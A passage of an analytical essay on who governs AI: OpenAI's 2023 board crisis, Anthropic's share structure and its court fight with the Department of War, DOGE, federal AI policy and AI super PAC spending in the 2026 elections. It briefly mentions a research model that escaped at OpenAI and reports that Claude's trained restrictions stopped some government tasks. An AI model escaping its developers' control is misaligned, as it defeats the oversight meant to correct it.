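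OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for the company afterwards. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever signed it, although he was one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. When Altman came back, three of those four directors left the board. Legal control of an AI company evidently gives directors much less power if the staff and the main supplier of money and computing oppose them.

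Anthropic has tried a different design, which it set out in its filing to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) describes how control is split between a trust and the company's seven co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote. The co-founders hold that share through a company of their own, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined.

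The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their financial reasons to take risks and is probably good for the public. They would still keep that vote, because their power doesn't depend on how much they own. Their control ends only after the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days, so three people could end up with control.

The trust is the main check on the founders, since the directors it elects can presumably replace the chief executive. Its power has no end date but can be amended, so the strength of that check depends heavily on who can amend it and how easily. The trustees might also face the same problem as OpenAI's board, since they would need the engineers to keep working for the company if they removed a popular chief executive.

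These arrangements mainly determine who governs, rather than governing people directly. They bind shareholders, who agreed to them by buying the stock, but contain almost nothing about users. Someone affected by Claude could not get a vote on its constitution by buying shares.

### What employees can do

The November 2023 letter shows how much power technical staff can have when they act together, but the case was unusual. The employees were supporting their chief executive, and many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees who oppose their managers have had much less success.

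In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers also refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win sensitive military work, and that managers postponed it. The protest delayed Google's military work by several years, but the company dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. By September 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) had used government records to describe close ties between the military and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

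In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about dangers from AI. OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped this practice a few weeks before the letter, after press reports. California has since passed a law, influenced in part by the letter, that protects some AI employees when they report catastrophic risks. This is the clearest example of employees gaining a protection that a company can't take back.

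Resignations from AI companies have mostly produced publicity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he thought current models were low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

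OpenAI announced stricter rules in November. It now requires safety cases, which are arguments from evidence that a system is safe, and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. The breach and the escaped research model are more likely causes than Robinson, since the company had already said in August that it was rewriting its safety framework.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged more employees to leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Many worried employees seem to have stayed, since Axios found plenty of them at both OpenAI and Anthropic in late November. The case for staying is that someone who cares about safety should be on duty when the monitoring system raises an alarm. The case for leaving is that these companies need people with scarce skills, and those who stay help build the models.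 In 2023 a threat by OpenAI employees to leave worked within days because nearly all of them made it at once. People who leave one at a time give up their influence inside and don't disrupt the company enough to change its plans.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In the hardest case, a company refused a government's demand. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, had been using "Claude Gov", a special version of Anthropic's Claude, since March 2025. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

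In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its limits on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet handle autonomous killing reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

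Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

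The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company. He accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism and of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the armed forces answered to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Marc Andreessen had made almost the same complaint about regulators.

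The department's conduct was less consistent than this suggests. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive and the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote a memorandum on 2 March calling Anthropic an unacceptable security threat. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "I think we are very close here."

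Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two different laws. The courts came to opposite conclusions:

| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law the department used | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
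| Could Anthropic disrupt military use of Claude? | It has no access to a model once the department has it | The restrictions it trains into Claude had already stopped some government tasks |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

The statutes' wording explains part of this, since "any person" covers a well-intentioned American supplier more easily than "an adversary" does. But the judges also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on timing, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and the department acted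 only when negotiations failed. The district court gave more weight to what officials said, including Michael's complaint that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Both accounts may be partly true. A refusal probably started the dispute, and anger at public criticism would help explain why the punishment went so far beyond ending a contract.

The district court has the better evidence on the technology. The two disputed limits were "purely contractual". Anthropic couldn't enforce them with software, couldn't see what the military typed and couldn't change or switch off a model after delivery. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The district court's record includes a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

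The appeals judges' worry is still reasonable in general. They quoted Amodei's description of training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality", and a general might wonder what such a system would do in a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But a supplier's promise to allow all lawful uses wouldn't reveal how its model will behave. OpenAI and Google also train their models to behave in certain ways, and a supplier can make that promise and still deliver a model that refuses an order.

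The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law did not authorise the department's action. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. For now the designation under the 2018 law stands, but the district court has set aside the other one.

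The best evidence that Anthropic wanted to govern the military is Michael's statement that, at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the company would have been deciding during an operation whether soldiers could use a tool. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the supplier of a mission-critical system shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses.

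But the Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's decisions because, as Hegseth told Amodei, it had many other vendors. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (roughly, "Pentagon and Anthropic in conflict: Claude removed"; 정, 2026), a Korean article that cites the BBC, reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, missing its target of the end of August because Claude was part of so many systems. Google, xAI and OpenAI took over more of the work. Anthropic was a difficult supplier, but it did not govern the Pentagon, which could replace it in eight months.

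The government had far more power over Anthropic, and it had a mandate because voters had elected the president who gave the order. But that mandate had limits, and the district court found nothing in the 2010 law that let Hegseth forbid contractors to do unrelated business with the company. Employees of OpenAI and Google, whose firms stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The brief didn't persuade the majority, and the employees' companies still took the work.

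The limit on surveillance mattered most to Americans who had no part in the negotiations. If Amodei was right that the law had not caught up with AI, then "all lawful uses" included some that Congress had never considered, and a clause in one company's usage policy was taking the place of a statute. A statute would have applied to every supplier and to the department itself, whereas the clause applied only to Claude, so the department avoided it by changing suppliers.

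## Technologists in government and in elections

Technologists can also join the government that makes the rules, or spend money to influence elections. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Donald Trump, and when Trump returned to office in January 2025, Musk joined the administration to shrink the government.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by renaming the US Digital Service, a White House office whose engineers had been fixing government websites since 2014, and ordering agencies to take in DOGE teams. It was not really a department, since only Congress can create one. Its teams included software engineers, some barely out of college, as well as lawyers and executives. They gained access to the Treasury's payment system and the government's personnel records, cancelled thousands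 of contracts, and helped shut down USAID, the foreign aid agency.

It was hard to tell who ran DOGE. In February 2025 a White House official told a federal court that Musk was only an adviser, with no authority to make decisions himself. About two weeks later Trump told Congress that Musk headed it. DOGE had a better mandate than an AI company, because voters had elected the president who set it up. But the Senate never had a chance to vote on Musk's appointment, and people who lost a grant or a job couldn't easily find out who had made the decision.

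Musk had talked of saving $2 trillion. DOGE eventually claimed about a tenth of that on its website, and reporters found large mistakes in its lists, including an $8 million contract entered as $8 billion. Total federal spending rose in 2025, but the civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth, mostly because people resigned or retired, often under a program that paid them to leave.

Some DOGE engineers tried to use AI in place of officials' judgement. In June 2025, ProPublica reported that Sahil Lavingia, a software founder, had written a program to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program used a language model to classify contracts as "munchable" or not, based on the first few pages of each. The model sometimes put the value of a contract worth thousands of dollars at $34 million. Lavingia said he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply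 follow its output, and the department said its staff checked the results. A good engineer can easily write such a program, but judging whether a hospital can do without a contract requires knowledge of that hospital. Hayek similarly objected that central planners lack local knowledge.

Musk left at the end of May 2025, as he reached the 130-day annual limit for temporary government employees. He soon fell out with Trump over the budget. In November, Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. Several of its staff had moved to other government jobs. Kupor had previously worked at Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's firm.

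### Investors and officers

DOGE employed engineers, but investors had more influence over AI policy. David Sacks, who co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures, became Trump's "AI and crypto czar", an advisory post that does not require Senate confirmation. Michael Kratsios, who had worked for the investor Peter Thiel and for the data company Scale AI, took over the White House science office. Sriram Krishnan, who became senior policy adviser on AI, had worked on products at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter before becoming a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Of the three, he had the strongest claim to belong to the technical community. Vice President JD Vance, also a former venture capitalist, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

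White House ethics waivers allowed Sacks to keep his job at Craft while he advised the president. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had hundreds of technology investments that his policies could help. His spokeswoman denied any conflict and said that government service had cost him money. Both claims could be true of his service up to then, but a waiver doesn't stop an adviser from thinking about what his investments will be worth later.

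The Army also brought in technologists. In June 2025 it commissioned four directly as lieutenant colonels in the reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. Their unit, Detachment 201, is named after the code a web server sends when it has created something new. The officers were to serve about 120 hours a year, advising on technology rather than commanding troops. They have much less power than Sacks had, but their companies compete for military work, so a general may be getting advice from an officer whose company wants to sell to the military.

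### The AI Action Plan

The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025 under the names of Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, credits Krishnan with shaping the plan. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, drafted much of it.

The plan recommends more than 90 actions by federal agencies, and most of them would make AI easier to build. Under the plan, agencies would issue permits for data centres and power lines faster, look for federal rules that hold AI back, encourage open-weight models and help American companies sell AI to allies. They would also consider a state's AI laws when awarding certain funds, so a state with "burdensome" rules might get less.

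Other parts of the plan conflict with effective accelerationism. It directs agencies to test frontier models for national security risks and to support research on how models work and how to control them. It would also require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. These measures depend on officials already knowing enough about AI to guard against some of its dangers, but Verdon wants no regulation of AI until people understand it better.

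The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, is responsible for most of the testing. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and nobody gave a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). An office that keeps losing its leaders may struggle to carry out the tests a plan promises.

### The drive to override state laws

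Accelerationists in Washington put most of their effort into preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that states have passed most of America's AI legislation, and that the industry says 50 sets of rules would slow its work and help China.

The first attempt to block state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years, without putting any federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December Trump signed an executive order that could not repeal state AI laws but directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states.

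Later proposals to override state AI laws offered more in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years as part of a federal framework. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September Senate negotiators were working on a draft much further from the original idea. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would override state laws but also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

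An accelerationist might well prefer the state laws to that bargain. *Failing the Future*, a spring 2026 essay by Leicht, who wants accelerationism to survive, describes the movement's domestic record as a draw. Its lobbyists had not won a moratorium on state laws, and their opponents had not won substantial federal regulation. That was a poor result when Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. Leicht blames a strategy of stalling, because people who argue that no rules are necessary can't also propose good ones, so when a frightened public demands action, politicians will use other people's plans.

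### Who runs AI policy now

By the end of 2026, most of the technology investors had left their AI posts at the White House. Krishnan left at the end of June to start an outside institution for AI policy. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff and a veteran campaign manager, had already taken charge. She coordinated the departments for about eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.

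Jay Clayton, a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, took on Sacks's old title of AI czar in October while remaining director of national intelligence. He leads a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", which will coordinate the government's dealings with AI, according to Duster (2026) in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. The job also covers broad domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) explains in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

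Wiles then left too, and on 6 November Trump replaced her as chief of staff with Stephen Miller, an adviser best known for immigration policy (White House, *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff*, 2026). Two weeks later Porter (2026), in *Stephen Miller's Role in Official's Sudden WH Exit Exposed*, reported that Miller had pushed out Sean Cairncross, the White House's cybersecurity chief, after a series of strange technical outages. The Information said this left a void in AI and cyber policy that the White House was trying to fill.

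Technologists still have ways to be heard. Vance sits on Clayton's task force, and in March 2026 Trump appointed the first members of a council of science and technology advisers, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the council's role as advisory. The council can't make rules, and a lawyer and a political aide now decide how much of its advice to use.

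### Trump's autumn

Trump's public position on AI risk also changed. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax’* (2026). Eight days later Reuters and Ipsos published a poll in which three-quarters of Americans worried that AI companies were doing far too little to prevent serious harm. On 29 September Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign an accord on the safety of frontier models. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to Xinhua's *美国国家情报总监出任白宫AI事务主管* (roughly, "US intelligence director becomes White House AI chief"; 2026).

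On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Clayton's task force, which he announced on 4 October, has 120 days, until around the end of January 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The task force will look at how companies report leaks, hacking and other incidents, and how well the government could respond to an emergency.

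In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In ten weeks he went from denying the danger to admitting it but opposing strong rules anyway. The change so far is mainly in tone, since a company could still ignore the September accord without breaking any law. The poll is a likely reason for the change, because an election was due on 3 November.

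### Two networks of donors

Technologists who don't want a government job can spend money on elections through a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks of super PACs, each with one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats, spent most of the AI-related election money in 2026.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

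Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of the money is spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The condition matters less than it seems to, because if a company pays for a group's policy work, the group's other donors can put more of their money into campaigns.

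The advertisements therefore showed voters a dispute between two groups of AI executives and investors. The donors named on both sides are rich, and salaried engineers have played a smaller part. That could change after OpenAI and Anthropic go public, when Leicht expects employees who care about safety to spend heavily on politics.

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a network of cryptocurrency super PACs that Andreessen's firm had helped fund. Fairshake spent heavily against a few candidates in 2024 and took credit when they lost, so that other politicians would be afraid to oppose the industry. The tactic works only if those politicians believe Fairshake's spending caused the defeats.

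### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first big target, and its investors were spending millions to keep him out of Congress. Bores, a New York state assembly member running for a seat in Manhattan, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He is also an engineer who has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at Palantir.

The published totals for this race look contradictory, but they count different things:

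| Amount | What it counts | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| More than $8.1 million | Leading the Future's spending against Bores | Stan |
| About $15 million | Public First's spending for Bores | Stan |
| $21.3 million | Both networks' spending for or against Bores, from federal records | Sledge |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending in all the 2026 primaries | Sledge |

The first two amounts add up to about $23 million, nearly $2 million more than Sledge's total for the race. Different closing dates or a different selection of committees could easily explain the gap. By either total, the two networks put more than two-fifths of their primary money into one district.

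Bores finished second in June. Leading the Future had opposed him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and didn't share the group's views. Public First, which supported Bores, had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. Neither network can show that its money decided the result, since they spent on opposite sides and voters had other reasons to prefer Lasher.

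Leicht saw this problem before the vote. He argued that a super PAC that wants to frighten politicians needs a result that people won't keep arguing about. The attacks had raised Bores's profile and brought him donations, and other moderates might conclude that fighting Leading the Future was a good way to get publicity and money.

### The November results

After the primary, the AI networks became much more cautious. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where a donation may earn a candidate's gratitude but doesn't decide the result.

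The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune count that Stan cites. Stan puts the AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, including the primaries.

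A much larger figure of $250 million, reported after the election in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), combines spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries. About $170 million of it came from crypto, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which leaves about $80 million for AI, roughly the amount Stan gives. White also found that the two industries' side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races, but this result covers both industries, so it doesn't show how effective the AI spending was.

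The results were bad for Leading the Future, but they don't prove that its money was useless or that it put voters off. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and in a year like that many Republicans lose regardless of who pays for their advertisements. The network has just over $20 million left. Sam Altman, whose company's president helped fund the network, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

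From January the industry will have to ask a Democratic Congress to preempt state AI laws. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the election won't end the patchwork of state laws but could still lead to a federal standard, along with tougher oversight. If so, the industry will probably have to make larger concessions again to override the states.

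On the same day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, most of which concerned a single town or county. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), which lists electricity bills, water and air pollution as the main complaints. The measures were held in places where people had already organised against data centres, so the national public may be less hostile. People who vote against a noisy building next door may have no opinion about AGI, but they can still slow AI development because AI companies need data centres.

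### Did effective accelerationism cause this?

Andreessen put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile, wrote the movement's best-known manifesto and helped pay for its largest political campaign. A partner and a former partner of his firm took government jobs. These facts do not show that effective accelerationism took over American AI policy, because people can share an idea with a government without having caused its actions.

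In *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, Metcalf (2025) argues that accelerationism unites Trump, who has reportedly never used a computer, with technology billionaires who would otherwise have little in common with him. On his account, the billionaires believe that whoever controls the government's computer systems controls the government, and that AI will let them remake society without persuading anyone. He quotes Thiel, who in 2010 called technology an "incredible alternative to politics". DOGE's rush into the Treasury's payment system is good evidence that Musk saw control of the government's computer systems as control of the government.

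Metcalf uses the word "accelerationism" very loosely, though. He defines it as trying to speed up the collapse of existing institutions, and applies it to Land, the blogger Curtis Yarvin (Mencius Moldbug), Verdon and Andreessen. He admits one could call the mixture incoherent. Verdon and Andreessen want civilisation to grow, and unlike Yarvin, neither has called for a monarch. Metcalf also says the best explanation for DOGE's cuts to medical research is a belief that AI will soon replace most scientists. A simpler explanation is that the administration wanted to spend less and disliked universities.

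Henry Farrell, a political scientist, gives a narrower account in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, which introduces a paper he wrote with Cosma Shalizi. Someone who thinks that the civil service exists to carry out the leader's programme, and that AGI is about to arrive, will see replacing civil servants with AI as a wonderful opportunity, because an AI won't stall or leak to the press. Farrell calls effective accelerationism "an important part of the intellectual mix" behind this, and sees a particular debt to Land. But he says that DOGE had many overlapping causes. He thinks it very unlikely that Russell Vought, the budget director, who had long wanted to bring the civil service under the president's control, had been reading manifestos of this kind.

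Farrell's mechanism is believable, but it doesn't fit the founders' case against central control, because DOGE tried to give the people at the top more control. DOGE should have worried anyone who took the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* seriously, though some accelerationists may have cheered it out of contempt for bureaucrats.

In *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, Gane and Burrows (2026) trace ideas shared by Thiel, Land and Yarvin to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg. The book predicted that technology would let a rich elite escape taxes and democratic government. Thiel has called it the most influential book he has read, and he wrote the preface to a new edition in 2020. Gane and Burrows describe their method as "affinity-tracing rather than causal demonstration". They show that events are consistent with the book's ideas but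 leave open whether it helped shape this politics or reflected it.

Gane and Burrows don't always keep to this. At one point they write that DOGE put Yarvin's programme into practice, which sounds like a causal claim. DOGE did some of what Yarvin had recommended, since he wanted to dismiss the entire civil service. But politicians have promised to cut the bureaucracy for generations, and most of them had never heard of Yarvin. The ideas they trace are also mainly those of neoreaction, so even if we could prove that these ideas caused DOGE, we would learn little about Verdon's movement.

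Business interest explains much of the rest. Investors in AI companies make more money if those companies face fewer rules, so they would want preemption even without effective accelerationism. Founders already opposed tight regulation in the 2017 survey by Broockman and colleagues. When Andreessen endorsed Trump in 2024, he complained about the Biden administration's treatment of crypto and AI and about a proposed tax on unrealized investment gains. His firm had also used the same electoral method to support crypto, a cause that didn't depend on any theory about intelligence or the universe.

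Financial interest can't explain everything, because Brockman and Amodei are in the same business and supported opposite sides. A desire for rules that smaller rivals can't afford could explain Anthropic's position, but not why OpenAI's president paid to prevent such rules, since OpenAI is just as able to afford them. The two men seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is and what governments should do about it. Beliefs therefore affect where the money goes, even if the relevant belief is much simpler than anything in e/acc's founding notes.

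Rivalry with China is a third explanation, and it too is older than e/acc. Trump signed an order on keeping America's lead in AI in February 2019. Joe Biden restricted sales of advanced chips to China and, in his last week in office, offered federal land for AI data centres. The Action Plan's full title begins with "Winning the Race". But the rivalry doesn't explain every decision either. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue, which made more sense as a business deal than as a way to stay ahead of China.

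Some of the administration's decisions suggest that effective accelerationists were not in charge. It tried to exclude Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, from government work. By June 2026 Trump was considering whether the government should buy stakes in AI companies, according to Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Effective accelerationists trust markets because they distrust governments, so they would be unlikely to want the government to own part of these companies.

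Effective accelerationism probably influenced people who already sympathized with it. It gave founders and investors a cheerful name for opposing regulation, and it introduced some of them to each other. Nobody has yet identified a federal policy that would have been different without it. When voters became frightened of AI in the autumn of 2026, Trump stopped using the word "hoax" within weeks and put a lawyer from the intelligence services in charge. This suggests that he had supported acceleration only while it helped him.

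## The case for letting technical communities govern AI

Somebody has to decide how fast to train AI models, how to test them and when to hold one back. The engineers, researchers and founders who build AI systems, here called the technical community, can reasonably claim that job without believing anything in e/acc's founding notes. They know the most about AI. They also control the systems and can change them immediately, whereas legislatures are slow. Other technical communities have governed themselves well, and governments, the obvious alternative, can be incompetent or abusive.

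None of these premises is enough by itself. Together they form the argument that builders would govern AI badly in some ways, but less badly than anyone else.

### Builders know most

People who train frontier models learn things that are hard to learn from outside, such as which safeguards fail under pressure and which safety test results to distrust. Officials may not know what to ask. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the top models for dangers, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Other agencies could hire engineers, but AI companies pay many times a civil servant's salary.

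However, knowing how a model works is different from knowing what it will do to schools or hospitals. An engineer can measure how often a model gets a drug dose wrong, but a nurse is more likely to know whether anyone on a busy ward would notice. AI builders are also unsure about their own subject. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Guillaume Verdon and Yoshua Bengio have both worked on machine learning, and they disagree completely about whether AI could kill everyone.

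Builders can reply that people who don't understand a model are even worse at predicting its effects, and that a developer can hire a nurse more easily than a health ministry can hire someone who has trained a frontier model. This makes builders indispensable as advisers, but it isn't yet a reason to give them the final say.

The philosopher Jason Brennan links political power to knowledge in *Against Democracy* (2016). He imagines a defendant whose jurors ignored the evidence, couldn't follow it, or had taken a bribe. Most people would think it wrong for the state to enforce that verdict. Brennan thinks voters, too, often ignore the evidence or can't follow it, because one vote is so unlikely to change a result that few people have a reason to study the issues. Yet election results, like verdicts, are forced on people who can't escape them. He concludes that everyone has a right to have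 competent people make high-stakes political decisions, competently and in good faith.

This would justify giving the competent more political power, an arrangement Brennan calls epistocracy. Voters might have to pass an exam, or people who knew more might get extra votes. A council of knowledgeable citizens might be able to veto laws but not make them. In another version, everyone votes and takes a short test of political knowledge, and statisticians then estimate how the same public would have voted if everyone had got full marks.

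Brennan argues only that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling, and rejects the idea that expertise gives anyone a right to rule. This position is easier to defend but less useful to AI builders. Brennan's exams would cover basic political facts and social science, where an excellent programmer might do poorly. The example of the bribed juror is also awkward for AI builders, since an employee with several million dollars in shares has a strong interest in whether the company delays a release. The veto council probably suits AI best, because its members could prove their technical knowledge, sell their shares, and block a reckless decision without having the power to give orders. But somebody would have to write the exam, and there is no established answer to how dangerous AI is.

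### Law is slow

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a new technology easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, businesses and habits depend on it, and "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming". One of Collingridge's examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust from untarred roads.

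Legislators have less time to regulate AI than they had to regulate cars. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while they were still negotiating. The act entered into force in August 2024 and most of its obligations started later, whereas a developer who notices a fault can do something about it the same week.

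But builders face Collingridge's dilemma too. Early car makers didn't foresee smog or suburbs any better than the royal commission did. AI developers may spot a fault inside a model before officials do, but they may learn of its effects on children or jobs no sooner than anyone else, because those effects appear in other people's lives. Companies also want their products to become hard to give up, because that keeps customers. Collingridge's book advised preferring technologies that stay easy to correct and continuing to look for mistakes. It did not conclude that engineers should take charge. For AI, its advice might mean preferring models that their developers can withdraw to models that anyone can download, which most accelerationists would strongly oppose.

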